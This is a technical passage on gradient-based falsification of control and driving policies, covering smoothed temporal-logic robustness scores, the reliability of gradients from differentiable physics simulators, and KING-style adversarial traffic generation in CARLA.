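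A very large β causes other problems. At β = 46, a gap of 20 m contributes exp(−920), which a computer rounds to zero, and if every term rounds to zero, the logarithm is undefined. Subtracting the smallest gap before taking exponentials prevents this, but the gradient still jumps almost as abruptly as that of the true minimum. *Exact Smooth Reformulations for Trajectory Optimization Under Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) shows that no finite β removes the error in general. Kapoor and colleagues describe the common compromise of starting with a smooth approximation and sharpening it toward the end of the optimization.

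Smoothing can also hide a failure. The matching soft maximum, (1/β)·log Σ exp(β·score), lies above the true maximum. Suppose a robot waits 0.2 m outside the goal region for 50 time steps and never enters. The exact score is −0.2, but with β = 10 the soft maximum is −0.2 + log(50)/10 = +0.19, which would count as reaching the goal. Damera, Matheu and colleagues (2026), in *SparseMax-∂STL*, found positive smoothed scores for motions that violated the requirement, both on a simulated wheeled robot and on a seven-joint arm working beside a person.

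Motion planners want a "sound" score, one that is positive only if the trajectory meets the requirement. Gilpin and colleagues achieve this by pairing the soft minimum with a weighted average that never exceeds the true maximum. Testers need the opposite guarantee, that a negative score means a violation. One way to get it is to negate the requirement and then apply a sound approximation to the negated formula. The order matters because, as *Specification-Aware Sparse Differentiation* (2026) points out, negating a lower bound produces an upper bound.

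Adding the largest possible error to the soft minimum gives the same guarantee for the four gaps. With β = 0.1, this raises the result from −7.4 m to +6.4 m and removes the false alarm. But the adjusted score can stay positive even when the cars collide.

The tester should therefore re-score every rollout with the exact rule, whichever approximation guides the search, even when the smooth score rates the rollout as safe. This takes almost no extra computation because the simulator has already computed the trajectory. *ScanSTL* (2026), a tool for evaluating STL formulas, keeps its smooth scores separate from its exact evaluator.

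Long rollouts also weaken the gradient by shifting more of it to moments when nothing is wrong. Damera and colleagues lengthened the arm's task from 10 to 80 seconds while holding each operator's worst-case error fixed. With a sound version of the soft minimum, the share of the gradient on the moments of violation fell from 0.22 to 0.04.

Their alternative, based on sparsemax, gives moment t the weight max(0, θ − gapₜ)/γ, where γ controls the smoothing and the threshold θ is chosen so that the weights add up to 1. For the four gaps with γ = 4, θ is 6, so the 2 m gap gets a weight of (6 − 2)/4 = 1, the others get zero, and the approximate minimum is exactly 2 m. The error is at most γ/2 however long the rollout is. In the arm's task, the share on the violating moments stayed at 1. Damera and colleagues claim an immediate advantage only for optimizers that rely on the gradient alone, such as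 plain gradient descent.

### What the search may change

The smallest search space is often the initial state, meaning each car's starting position and speed. The other road users then behave normally, so the failure does not depend on anyone driving strangely. *Safety-Critical Scenarios Emerge from Initial Scenes* takes this approach, although its generator mainly learned the weaknesses of one driving policy and did not transfer to others.

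**Action sequences.** A tester can also let the search choose every action of another car. If it sets acceleration and steering ten times a second, an eight-second rollout has 160 parameters per car. Gradient-based search works well with that many, but the resulting motion may be jerky or pointless. Holding each input constant over longer segments restricts the search. One of the competition's input formats allows only three constant segments in a 40-second rollout.

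**Latent codes.** A generative model trained on recorded traffic turns a list of numbers, called a latent code, into a complete scenario. Searching over latent codes keeps the scenarios close to the training data. *One Diffusion Model, Two Roles* (2026) uses a related method, in which adversarial cost functions steer a pretrained diffusion model as it generates the attacking car's motion. The attacker adapts to the tested planner at every time step, and the planner can remain a black box. Diffusion models are slow because they build each sample through many rounds of denoising. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025) describes such sampling as too slow for generating scenarios during training.

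Limits and penalties keep the search away from absurd scenarios. A hard limit, such as a maximum braking rate, only requires clipping the parameters after each step. A penalty adds a cost to the failure objective, as *KING* does when an attacking car leaves the road. Penalties can also come from a prior, a probability distribution over scenarios that experts write down or a program learns from data. Stanford AI Lab's *black box safety validation* distinguishes three goals here: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating how probable failure is. (*RADIUM* samples from a whole distribution of failures instead of looking for one.)

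In the car example, suppose the prior on the lead car's braking in each second is a normal distribution centered on zero, with the same spread in both seconds. The most likely crash is then the pair with the smallest b₀² + b₁² that satisfies 1.5·b₀ + b₁ = 10, which is about (4.6, 3.1). The earlier gradient search started from (4, 2) and went to the nearest crash, (4.92, 2.62), which is slightly less likely under this prior.

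Choosing the penalty's weight takes judgment. The search returns ordinary traffic without failures if the weight is too high, and may exploit mistakes in the simulator if it is too low. *SPHINX* (Do, Cao and colleagues, 2026) warns about such exploitation, and warns that two crashes with the same score can have different causes, such as recognizing a vehicle too late or steering unsteadily.

Some choices have no gradient under any objective. Do and colleagues list road layout, the state of traffic lights and the types of road users among the discrete parts of a scenario. A scene can have two cars or three but nothing in between, so there is no small change to differentiate. The practical solution is to choose the discrete parts by enumeration or black-box search and run a gradient search over positions, speeds and actions within each choice. Discrete states inside the requirement are easier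 to make continuous. In *Accelerated Learning with Linear Temporal Logic using Differentiable Simulation*, Bozkurt, Belta and Lin (2025) gave these states soft labels instead of all-or-nothing ones. This made the objective differentiable, and they used it to train controllers.

### Falsifying neural controllers

*Gray-box Adversarial Testing for Control Systems with Machine Learning Component* (Yaghoubi and Fainekos, 2018) avoids the non-smooth score without using a soft minimum. While computing the exact robustness, its tool finds the critical time, when the trajectory comes closest to a violation, and the nearest point at which the violation would occur. The search then minimizes the squared distance between that point and the trajectory at the critical time. The gradient comes from a backward pass through linear approximations of the complete system, including the controller. The method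 is called gray-box because common engineering software can supply these approximations, so the tester doesn't need the system's equations.

One test system was a steam condenser controlled by a recurrent neural network. The search could vary the steam flow only between 3.99 and 4.01, and the pressure had to stay between 87 and 87.5 during the last five seconds of a 35-second run. Gradient descent alone reduced the robustness from about 0.2 to 0.0003 but did not make it negative from any of three starting points. Random sampling and simulated annealing, a black-box method, each failed in all 50 attempts, with about 600 simulations per attempt. When the search switched from either method to gradient descent after getting stuck, every attempt succeeded, taking an average of 87 simulations with random sampling and 62 with annealing.

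The result is strong evidence for combining the two kinds of search, at least on this system. But the failures were slight, with an average robustness of about −0.002 for a pressure band 0.5 wide, so a small modeling error could make them disappear.

More recent work does not need even the linear approximations. Kötz, Sjöberg and Åkesson (2026), in *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression*, tested a neural controller that holds a magnet in the air above a coil. The tester chooses a reference position between 1 and 3, which may change during the run. Whenever the magnet is off by more than a tolerance, it must settle again within two seconds and stay settled for one. Their method, FalConN, works as follows:

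1. It runs the real benchmark model once with random reference positions.
2. It trains a small neural network to reproduce the motion of the magnet and controller together, then fits a formula to the network.
3. An optimizer uses the formula's exact derivatives to find reference positions that minimize a smoothed robustness score.
4. The benchmark model runs with those positions, and a separate program computes the exact score. If it is negative, the search ends. Otherwise the new data goes into the next round of training.

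Kötz and colleagues allowed 10 rounds and repeated the whole procedure 10 times for each of three requirements. They took the other tools' results from the 2024 competition report. FReaK was the only competitor to falsify all three requirements in every attempt:

| Requirement | FalConN: successes, average runs | FReaK, free inputs | FReaK, restricted inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settle within 3% | 10 of 10, 3.0 | 10 of 10, 2.0 | 10 of 10, 37.2 |
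| Settle within 4% | 10 of 10, 2.4 | 10 of 10, 30.9 | 10 of 10, 534.0 |
| Detailed settling in the first 3 seconds | 6 of 10, 4.8 | 10 of 10, 192.3 | 10 of 10, 165.3 |

The 3% requirement is easy, since uniform random search with free inputs needed only 38.6 runs. The 4% requirement is the better demonstration, because three of the other tools never falsified it with free inputs. FalConN was less reliable on the third requirement, but its budget was also far smaller. The run counts exclude training and optimization time, which matters little if each run is a physical experiment but much more if the simulator is fast.

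The inputs also differed. FalConN could change the reference position at every time step, which was 0.2 seconds for the settling requirements, and it violated those requirements by changing the position rapidly. The 2026 rules require jumps to be at least three seconds apart, even for free inputs. If the 2024 rules were the same, the competing tools had a harder task.

The experiment also shows why the exact check matters. FalConN used a β of 2, and the outermost "always" in the settling requirements covers 181 time steps. The smoothing error of that operator alone can reach log(181)/2 = 2.6, which is more than the distance between the lowest and highest reference positions. The search still worked because FalConN used the smoothed score only to find candidate inputs, then checked them with the exact score on the benchmark model. Kötz and colleagues discarded real violations when the optimizer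 had not converged, to avoid crediting their method for lucky finds, but a tester would keep those violations.

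## Checking whether the gradients can be trusted

Re-scoring a rollout with the exact rule catches false alarms but not wrong gradients. A search that follows a wrong gradient usually ends without finding a failure, which looks the same as testing a safe policy. Testers therefore have to check the gradients separately. Most of the work they can draw on comes from researchers who use simulator gradients to train policies.

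### When the outcome jumps

A derivative describes one rollout. Often a tester would rather know the average effect over many similar scenarios, each with a small random change to the wind, say. Let J(φ) be the failure objective at scenario parameter φ, and let w be noise from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Two formulas estimate how the average of J(φ + w) changes with φ:

first-order estimate = average of J′(φ + w)

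zeroth-order estimate = average of (J(φ + w) − J(φ))·w/σ²

The first-order estimate averages derivatives from the simulator. The zeroth-order estimate uses only outcomes, and it is positive if outcomes tend to be higher when the noise is positive.

*Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2022) uses a step function to show how far the first-order and zeroth-order estimates can differ. Suppose J is 0 for negative φ and 1 otherwise, and the tester is at φ = 0 with σ = 1. Half the samples give 0 and half give 1. Raising φ slightly increases the share of ones at a rate of 0.40 per unit (the height of the normal curve at its peak), so the correct gradient is 0.40. But the derivative is 0 on both sides of the step, and a random sample practically never lands exactly on it, so every sampled derivative is 0. The first-order estimate is therefore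 0, with a variance of 0, however many samples are taken. The zeroth-order estimate approaches 0.40, with a standard error of about 0.06 for 100 samples.

The yes-or-no objective from the previous section is such a step, but a distance can also jump if the motion changes abruptly. In one of Suh and colleagues' examples, a thrown ball either clears a wall or hits it, so the distance it travels jumps at the angle where it clips the top. A driving policy that either overtakes or waits can cause a similar jump in the miss distance.

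Many simulators replace a jump with a steep ramp. Friction is a common case, because the friction force on a sliding object reverses when the object's direction does. With a ramp, the first-order estimate is correct on average but can be far off in any one batch. If the ramp in the example is 0.01 wide, its slope is 100 and only 0.4% of the samples land on it. In a batch of 100, there is a 67% chance that none does, and the estimate is again 0 with no variance. If one sample lands on the ramp, the estimate is 1, which is 2.5 times the true value. Matching the precision of 100 zeroth-order samples would take more than 11,000 first-order ones.

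Suh and colleagues call this empirical bias. A gradient sample has (β, Δ, S)-empirical bias if, with probability at least 1 − β, it belongs to a group whose average is at least Δ away from the true average and whose members all lie within S of the group's average. In the ramp example, β is 0.004, Δ is 0.4 and S is 0. The scatter of samples normally indicates how reliable their average is, but here it is misleadingly small.

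Automatic differentiation can give the wrong derivative even for a smooth function. *Same Physics, Different Gradients* (Shu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives the example max(0, x) − max(0, −x). This equals x, so its derivative is 1 everywhere. But software commonly sets the derivative of max(0, x) to 0 at x = 0, so it computes a derivative of 0 there. Exact zeros are not rare in simulations. For example, the car-following simulation starts with a closing speed of 0.

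### When small changes grow

The gradient of a long rollout contains a product with one factor per time step. If each step enlarges a small change by 10%, then 100 steps enlarge it by 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800 times. If each step shrinks it by 10%, only 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003, of it remains. In a real simulator the factors are matrices, and their eigenvalues (the factors by which they stretch certain directions) correspond to the 1.1 or the 0.9. Kučera and Zimmermann measured growth by a factor of 1.13 per step on rough terrain.

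A shrinking gradient can be correct. If a policy steers back to the middle of the lane after a gust, the gust should have almost no effect on the car's position ten seconds later.

A huge gradient can also be correct and still be nearly useless. *Gradients are Not All You Need* (Metz, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) showed this on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot in Brax, with a neural-network policy that chose its actions partly at random. Along a line through the space of policy weights, the training loss was smooth for short rollouts but extremely jagged for longer ones. Averaging over the policy's random choices made the curve smooth again, yet the variance of the first-order gradient still grew exponentially with the length of the rollout. Everything was computed in double precision, so coarse rounding is an unlikely explanation.

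Averaging more samples reduces the noise slowly, because the standard error falls only with the square root of the number of samples. If the standard deviation of the gradients grows by 10% per step, every ten additional steps multiply the number of samples needed for the same standard error by 6.7.

The zeroth-order estimate can be better here, even though it ignores the derivatives. Metz and colleagues illustrate this with a gentle bowl-shaped curve with small ripples, which become steeper but no taller as they are made narrower. The variance of the first-order estimate grew as the ripples narrowed, while the variance of the zeroth-order estimate stayed the same because it depends on heights rather than slopes.

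Repeated contact can cause such growth. Shu and colleagues simulated launching a chain of masses and springs between two walls at slightly different speeds, and the spread of the resulting derivatives grew about seventyfold between 40 and 1,300 steps. With a single wall, the chain bounced once and the spread stayed flat. Metz and colleagues note that restricting a simulation to states without contact can restore stability, but that optimization tends to move toward the unstable regions. Searching for falls and collisions means deliberately moving toward those regions.

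### Gradients through a bounce

*Differentiable Physics Simulations with Contacts* (Zhong, Han and Brikis, 2022) compares the four families of contact model on a problem with a known answer. A ball starts at a height of 1 m and moves downward at 2 m/s, without gravity. It bounces off the floor without losing speed, and the run ends after one second, or 480 steps. If the ball starts 1 cm higher, it reaches the floor later, has less time to rise and ends 1 cm lower. The derivative of the final height with respect to the starting height is therefore −1.

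| Contact model | Implementation | Derivative |
|---|---|---|
| Exact answer | formula | −1.00 |
| Complementarity conditions | Nimble | −1.00 |
| Convex optimization | with time of impact | −1.00 |
| Convex optimization | without time of impact | +1.00 |
| Penalty springs | Warp | −1.57 |
| Penalty springs | Brax | +1.00 |
| Position-based dynamics | Warp | 0.00 |
| Position-based dynamics | Brax | −0.002 |

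The +1.00 without time of impact is the exact derivative of what the program computes. Without time of impact, the simulator reverses the ball's velocity at the end of the time step in which it hits the floor. Starting 1 mm higher usually leaves the bounce in the same time step, so the whole path shifts up by 1 mm. The ball covers 4.2 mm per step, so each time the starting height rises by that much, the bounce moves to the next step and the final height drops by 8.3 mm. Overall, the final height falls at the right rate, but only through these jumps, which the derivative leaves out. A shorter time step makes the jumps smaller and more frequent, but the slope between them stays at +1.

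The remedy for this kind of contact model is to compute the time of impact, the moment within the step when the ball touches the floor, and let the ball rise for the rest of the step, as Nimble already does. Position-based dynamics has a different problem, because it always puts the ball exactly on the floor after a collision, which erases the effect of the starting height. Zhong and colleagues could only suggest that details such as stiffness explain why the two spring implementations give gradients with opposite signs.

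A wrong gradient sometimes changes what the search finds without making it fail. In a second task, the search had to find an initial velocity that would make a bouncing ball hit a target. Every implementation succeeded, but their initial derivatives for horizontal velocity had different signs, and the searches ended with two quite different throws. A tester could therefore find different crashes with different engines, and might wrongly attribute the difference to the policy.

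In a third task, where one ball had to strike another, none of the implementations reproduced the exact gradient, although several found nearly optimal solutions. In *Improving Gradient Computation for Differentiable Physics Simulation with Contacts*, Zhong, Han and colleagues (2023) traced part of the problem to the direction of the impact. The simulators calculated that direction from the balls' overlapping positions at the end of the time step, so it changed abruptly whenever the collision moved to another step. Using the time of impact to correct both the positions and the velocities lowered the final loss in a similar two-ball task from 0.3616 to 0.3151, close to the theoretical optimum of 0.3115. Correcting only the positions gave 0.3949, which was worse than making no correction.

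### Adaptive steps and contacts from distance

*Differentiable Simulation of Hard Contacts with Soft Gradients for Learning and Control* repeats the bounce with a point mass and two contact models. The gradient has the wrong sign at every step size for ideal elastic contact, as the jumps above suggest. With penalty contact, the errors shrink as the time step gets shorter, because the spring force builds up smoothly and short steps can follow it.

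Very short steps throughout would make the simulation too slow, so DiffMJX, the paper's modified version of MJX, adapts the time step. It computes each step with two methods of different accuracy and estimates the error from the difference between their results. If the error is too large, it repeats the step with a shorter time step. The simulation therefore slows down only around impacts. For a bouncing cube, this reduced the gradient error by several orders of magnitude with the same amount of computation. The developers also had to smooth parts of the collision detection for boxes, capsules and cylinders, where the code switched abruptly between cases.

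More accurate integration does not help when the hand passes 1 mm above a cup, because the correct derivative there is zero. For this case, the same paper proposes "contacts from distance". The forward rollout uses the normal physics, but the backward pass uses derivatives from a second version in which contact forces begin to act shortly before the bodies touch. In a simulated tennis task where the ball initially misses both of the player's hands, planning succeeded with contacts from distance but not with ordinary gradients. A gradient-free planner that sampled many action sequences came close.

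These derivatives include a force that was absent from the rollout, so a tester can search with them but should not report them as sensitivities. The same limit applies to the simplified gradient that Kučera and Zimmermann used on rough terrain.

Fast simulators often stop the solver early, which can also make a gradient computed with the implicit function theorem inaccurate. Shu and colleagues tested this on a chain of 24 masses joined by springs, comparing such a gradient with the exact derivative of the iterations the solver had run. With stiff springs and up to ten iterations, the two gradients were nearly at right angles.

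The practical harm depended on the task. Shu and colleagues used both gradients to fit spring stiffnesses to target positions. The two did about equally well from two iterations onward when the same unfinished solver had generated the targets. But when a fully converged solver had generated them, the exact derivative did better in all 40 trials at one, two and four iterations.

### Smoothing and mixing

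Randomized smoothing deals with jumps by replacing J(φ) with its average over random noise. The average of a step function is a smooth curve, with a useful slope on both sides of the jump. Noise also helps where the outcome is flat. If the height of the robot's hand varies by a few millimeters, some rollouts knock over the cup, so the average depends on the height. The noise has to be large enough to reach the jump, but if it is too large, the average mixes scenarios that have little in common.

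Smoothing doesn't fix the first-order estimate, which gave 0 in the step example even though the average was smooth. The zeroth-order estimate works, but Suh and colleagues' bound on its variance grows in proportion to the number of noisy inputs, counted over all time steps. By that bound, perturbing the drone task's 1,280 wind parameters would take 320 times as many rollouts as perturbing 4 parameters, for the same precision.

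A compromise is to mix the two:

mixed estimate = α·(first-order estimate) + (1 − α)·(zeroth-order estimate)

Choosing α by variance alone fails when the first-order estimate has empirical bias. The rule α = V₀/(V₀ + V₁), where V₁ and V₀ are the variances of the first-order and zeroth-order estimates, gives more weight to the estimate with lower variance. In the step example, V₁ is 0, so α is 1 and the first-order estimate gets all the weight even though it is wrong.

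Suh and colleagues therefore limit α, the weight on the first-order estimate, so that the uncertainty of the zeroth-order estimate plus α times the distance between the two estimates does not exceed a tolerance γ. For example, if the first-order estimate is 0, the zeroth-order estimate is 0.40, the uncertainty is 0.06 and the tolerance is 0.16, then α can be at most 0.25. At that value, the mixed estimate is 0.30.

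In a small simulation where one block had to push another through a spring, the first-order estimate did better than the zeroth-order one when the spring was soft, but worse when it was 100 times stiffer. *Bundled Contact Gradients* (2026) describes the same problem, in which gradient variance grows as contact stiffness approaches realistic values. In another simulation, a tennis-like game, a policy trained with the first-order estimate still missed many balls. The zeroth-order and mixed estimates both produced successful policies, and training was slightly faster with the mixed one.

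Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?*, repeated these experiments and found the tolerance hard to set. Across their tasks, suitable values ranged from 0.005 to 100 million. They propose a test for jumps that works with one setting throughout. It rests on the fact that outcomes can't vary much if all the derivatives are near zero, unless there is a jump between them. In simplified form, the test trusts the first-order estimate only if

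variance of derivatives ≥ 1.4·(variance of outcomes)/σ² − 2·(average derivative)²

For the step function, the left side is 0 and the right side is 1.4 × 0.25 = 0.35. The test fails, so the method uses only the zeroth-order estimate.

Onoda and colleagues then asked how much jumps matter on standard robot benchmarks. They trained policies for Hopper, a one-legged robot, with contacts made 50 times stiffer, and for Ant, with contacts made 10 times stiffer. A method that has no test for jumps and weights the two estimates only by variance, separately for each time step and each action, did best on Ant and also beat ordinary variance weighting on Hopper. Suh and colleagues' method did no better on Ant than ordinary variance weighting, even after tuning. In the stiff pushing task, too, the problem was variance, although Onoda and colleagues had expected bias.

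The finding has limits, because variance weighting alone stalled in the friction and tennis tasks, where the jumps are severe. Controlling variance is the more urgent problem on common benchmarks, but a new task may not resemble them. Shu and colleagues add that the result doesn't show that chaos causes the variance or settle anything about deployed robots.

### From training to testing

All these comparisons come from training policies, planning motions or fitting models. Gradients go wrong in the same ways in testing, because these failures depend on the simulator and the rollout rather than on how the gradient is used. How much each failure matters is probably different in testing.

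One way to check the gradients when testing a policy is to plant a failure, for example by weakening the policy's braking until it must crash in a known scenario, and see whether the search finds it. Testing needs such a check because it lacks the signal available in training, where the reward stops improving if the gradients are bad.

Jumps may also matter more in testing than Onoda and colleagues' benchmarks suggest. Training averages over many rollouts, most of them far from any particular jump, but a search for failures targets the boundary between success and failure, which in contact tasks is often a jump. Driving tests can avoid contact jumps by ending the run at the collision. The remaining jumps come mainly from the decisions of the policy and of other road users.

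However, testers often vary far fewer parameters than a policy has weights. With 4 scenario parameters, the zeroth-order estimate takes so little compute that a tester may not need the simulator's derivatives for the search. The mixed estimates look more attractive with 1,280 parameters.

Gradient errors do the most harm when the report presents the derivative itself as a finding, such as that friction mattered more than wind, because no later rollout will automatically correct it. If the gradient is smoothed, it measures the effect on an average over nearby scenarios, so the report has to state how much noise was used.

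### Four checks

The checks below should cover several scenarios, including some close to failure, and use the same time step, solver iterations and numerical precision as the real tests.

**Compare with finite differences.** For a random direction d in the space of scenario parameters, compute

(J(φ + h·d) − J(φ − h·d)) / 2h

and compare it with the dot product of the gradient and d. Two rollouts test all the parameters together, and a handful of directions makes it unlikely that errors cancel out. The step h needs some care. Shu and colleagues give an idealized error of roughly h² plus the rounding error divided by h, which makes the best h about 0.004 in single precision and 0.000005 in double precision for a well-scaled problem. Since the real optimum varies, it is best to try a range of values.

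On a GPU, two identical runs can also differ slightly. *On the Numerical Reliability of Differentiable Physics-Based Optimization for Robotic Material Manipulation* (2026) compares the effect of a parameter change with this run-to-run variation. In one diagnostic, it accepts the sign of a finite difference only if the effect is ten times larger than the variation, but it doesn't propose this as a universal threshold.

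Agreement with finite differences shows that the gradient is right for the program, but the program may still model the physics incorrectly. In the bouncing-ball example, changing the starting height by 1 mm usually gives an estimate of +1, which matches the wrong derivative exactly, while changing it by 5 cm gives about −1. Disagreement between the estimates at small and large step sizes h is therefore a warning, and it can also reveal a policy whose gradients are masked. The check will fail for gradients that have been deliberately altered, as with contacts from distance.

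One check is to **halve the time step** while keeping the policy's action rate the same, because changing that rate would also change the policy's behavior. If the gradient changes a lot, the original step was too long for the contact forces. A large change in the outcomes means that the simulation itself is inaccurate.

This check can't detect the wrong sign in the ideal elastic bounce, because the sign is the same at every step size. It can also raise a false alarm in a chaotic rollout, where a shorter step changes the path and therefore the gradient, even if both gradients are correct.

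The tester can compare first-order and zeroth-order gradient estimates, using the same noise distribution but separate rollouts, and should compute a standard error for each. For the bouncing ball without time of impact, noise of a few centimeters in the starting height gives a first-order estimate of +1 with no variance and a zeroth-order estimate near −1. Suh and colleagues validated their own gradients this way, on a cost covering a single time step. A short run keeps the zeroth-order estimate precise and is good for catching programming errors, but it can't reveal problems that build up over time.

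With many parameters, the zeroth-order estimate may be so noisy that it is consistent with almost any first-order estimate. The two can also agree on a useless value. For example, if the hand is 1 mm above the cup and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 mm, almost no sampled rollout touches the cup, and both estimates are zero.

A tester can plot the size of the gradient on a logarithmic scale against the length of the rollout. Growth by a constant factor per step then appears as a straight line. Where the line climbs steeply, the tester can shorten the rollout by starting it closer to the suspected failure, or switch to the zeroth-order estimate.

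A gradient can have an ordinary size and still point the wrong way. Shu and colleagues computed the same gradient in single and double precision for a chain of masses and springs. After 20 steps the two directions were almost identical, but the cosine of the angle between them fell to 0.79 after 80 steps and 0.48 after 320. The size of the gradient did not reveal the problem, and at 80 steps the loss differed by only about 0.02%. Computing only the derivatives in double precision did not help, because the error came from rounding in the rollout. The tester should therefore repeat a few rollouts entirely in double precision and compare both the directions and sizes of the gradients.

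## Searching for traffic situations that make a driving policy crash

Traffic suits gradient search well because cars move smoothly under the bicycle model and the simulator can ignore contact forces. Testers still need to know whether gradients find more crashes than black-box search in the same computing time, and whether those crashes reveal faults in the policy. Hanselmann and colleagues provide unusually direct evidence on both questions. They compared KING with five black-box methods, giving each the same time limit, and then checked which crashes were avoidable.

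### Turning ordinary traffic into a collision

KING attacks driving policies in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. Its main target is AIM-BEV, a neural network trained to drive by imitating a rule-based expert. The network receives a bird's-eye-view grid of the road, the lanes and the other vehicles. This grid comes directly from the simulator's internal state, so the input contains no perception errors. AIM-BEV then plans four waypoints, which a conventional controller turns into throttle and steering commands.

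A search starts from harmless traffic, in which the expert drives one, two or four other cars along routes that pass close to the tested car. KING then treats the actions of these cars as free variables, with one throttle and one steering value per car in each of 80 time steps, which cover 20 seconds. That makes 160 scenario parameters for one attacking car and 640 for four. Each iteration works as follows:

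1. The bicycle model moves all the cars through the 20 seconds. The policy observes the altered traffic and reacts, so the tested car can brake or swerve.
2. If the tested car collides with an attacking car, the search ends successfully. The rollout does not count if an attacking car leaves the road or hits another attacking car.
3. Without a valid collision, the program computes the failure objective and runs a backward pass to get its derivative with respect to every action.
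4. The program shifts all the actions slightly in the direction that lowers the objective, and the next iteration begins.

The search gives up after 180 seconds on one GPU. The objective, which Hanselmann and colleagues spell out in their preprint, is a weighted sum of three costs:

cost = (average distance to the tested car) − λ·min(smallest distance between attacking cars, τ) + γ·(off-road penalty)

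The distance to the tested car is averaged over the whole rollout, and only the attacking car with the smallest average counts, which prevents all the traffic from converging on the tested car. The λ term pushes the closest pair of attacking cars apart only when they are within a safety margin τ of each other. The off-road penalty grows as an attacking car approaches the edge of the drivable area.

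Average distance measures danger only loosely. A car that drives alongside the tested car at 4 m for the whole run averages 4 m, while one that closes in steadily from 40 m and hits it averages about 20 m. The search therefore needs the collision check to determine whether an attack has worked. But the average has an advantage over the miss distance for gradient search, because every moment of the rollout contributes to its gradient.

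The backward pass also accounts for how long each action has to take effect. An extra 1 m/s² of acceleration during the first quarter of a second puts a car 4.9 m farther along its path after 20 seconds. The same change made one second before the end puts it only 0.2 m farther.

### Gradients against black-box search

KING computes gradients only along the direct path, so it works even on policies that drive from images rendered by CARLA's non-differentiable graphics engine. The direct path is also faster. AIM-BEV's policy and grid renderer are both differentiable, but including them in the gradient computation raised the time per iteration from 1.90 to 3.26 seconds. That reduces a 180-second search from about 95 iterations to 55.

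Hanselmann and colleagues tested each method on 80 routes from four CARLA towns, at three traffic densities. The methods included random search and CMA-ES, an evolutionary algorithm that samples variations of its best guess and adapts how widely it samples. They also included Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model to the scores so far; SimBA, which keeps any random change that improves the score; and Bandit-TD, which estimates a gradient from outcomes alone.

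| Search method | Crashes found, 1 attacking car | 2 cars | 4 cars | Overall | GPU seconds to reach 50%, 1 car | 4 cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KING (direct path) | 86.3% | 82.5% | 78.8% | 82.5% | 9.98 | 6.40 |
| Direct and indirect paths | 81.3% | 76.3% | 80.0% | 79.2% | 17.63 | 13.14 |
| CMA-ES | 67.5% | 75.0% | 62.5% | 68.3% | 9.34 | 9.39 |
| Random search | 62.5% | 68.8% | 68.8% | 66.7% | 9.25 | 15.22 |
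| Bayesian optimization | 63.8% | 68.8% | 63.8% | 65.0% | 11.88 | 22.12 |
| SimBA | 60.0% | 71.3% | 61.3% | 64.2% | 14.14 | 19.68 |
| Bandit-TD | 37.5% | 30.0% | 21.3% | 29.6% | not reached | not reached |

KING succeeded in 198 of 240 searches and CMA-ES in 164. The difference is 14 percentage points, or about 20% in relative terms, which is the figure in the paper's abstract.

With one attacking car, random search reached a 50% crash rate in 9.25 seconds, slightly sooner than KING. That is enough time for only about seven tries, so AIM-BEV was easy to crash on many routes, and KING's use of gradients saved no time on them. KING did better on the harder routes, raising the crash rate to 86.3%, while random search reached only 62.5% despite having time for more than a hundred further tries.

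With four attacking cars, KING was also clearly faster. Hanselmann and colleagues point out that black-box methods struggle to keep that many cars on the road and clear of each other. The objective probably helps KING here, because along the direct path it pulls only the closest attacking car toward the tested car. Little pushes the other three off their original routes, whereas a random change disturbs all four.

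The comparison between the two gradients is much less certain. The direct path alone succeeded in 8 more of the 240 searches than both paths together, but on one fewer route with four attacking cars. The version with both paths had an overall rate of 75.8% in the preprint and gained 8 searches in the later version of the paper, a change as large as the remaining gap. An equal time limit also favors the direct path mainly because it needs less computation, so the experiment does not show which gradient points in the better direction. AIM-BEV was too easy to crash to test the hypothesis that the indirect path matters more for robust policies.

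The small number of routes also makes it hard to measure improvements on KING. *SAGA* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adds a fourth cost, the speed difference between the attacking and the tested car, and reports a 2% improvement over KING, which is fewer than two of the 80 routes. With one attacking car, SAGA's rate is 86.25%, the same rate that KING's developers had published for KING.

The speed term is also puzzling. As printed, the formula adds the speed difference to a cost that the search minimizes. This favors an attacking car that matches the tested car's speed, which should make collisions milder. The figures behind SAGA's claim of greater variety are also inconsistent. More than 52% of its crashes fall into a single one of the ten categories, which limits the entropy (a measure of how evenly the crashes are spread) to 2.52 bits. The paper reports 2.84, so the two figures can't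 describe the same grouping of crashes.

### Could a better driver have avoided the crash?

A crash reveals a fault in the policy only if a competent driver could have avoided it. Hanselmann and colleagues replayed the attacks with four cars, this time with the rule-based expert driving the tested car. The expert found no safe way through about 20% of the scenarios. They sorted the avoidable crashes into six groups, including cut-ins, head-on collisions and failures to yield at intersections.

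The expert is an imperfect test of whether a crash was avoidable. It uses information the policy lacks to forecast the attacking cars' motion accurately, so it may avoid a crash that no driver with ordinary sensors could have foreseen. It also crashed on 3.7% of a separate set of dense intersection routes, so its failure doesn't prove that a crash was unavoidable.

KING also worked on TransFuser, a policy that drives from camera images and laser-scanner data. TransFuser crashed in at least 80% of the scenarios with four attacking cars. It had crashed on only 17.5% of the intersection routes, which used scenarios handwritten by CARLA's developers, the same rate as AIM-BEV. KING adapts its attack to the policy under test, unlike the handwritten scenarios, which are the same for every policy.

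Hanselmann and colleagues then used the attacks as training data. They collected about 300 avoidable crashes of AIM-BEV, held out 20% of them for testing, and fine-tuned the policy on the expert's solutions to the rest. As a control, they fine-tuned another copy on regular traffic only.

| Fine-tuning data | Crashes on held-out KING scenarios | Crashes on intersection routes | Route completed at intersections |
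|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 17.5% | 93.9% |
| Regular traffic only | 57.1% | 19.5% | 95.7% |
| KING scenarios only | 28.6% | 6.1% | 91.9% |
| Both | 28.6% | 8.1% | 94.4% |

In the control, extra training on regular traffic without attacks removed 43% of the crashes in the held-out scenarios. The attacking cars replay fixed trajectories in these scenarios, so a policy that drives a little faster or slower may miss them. Without the control, all of the drop from 100% to 28.6% would have looked like better collision avoidance.

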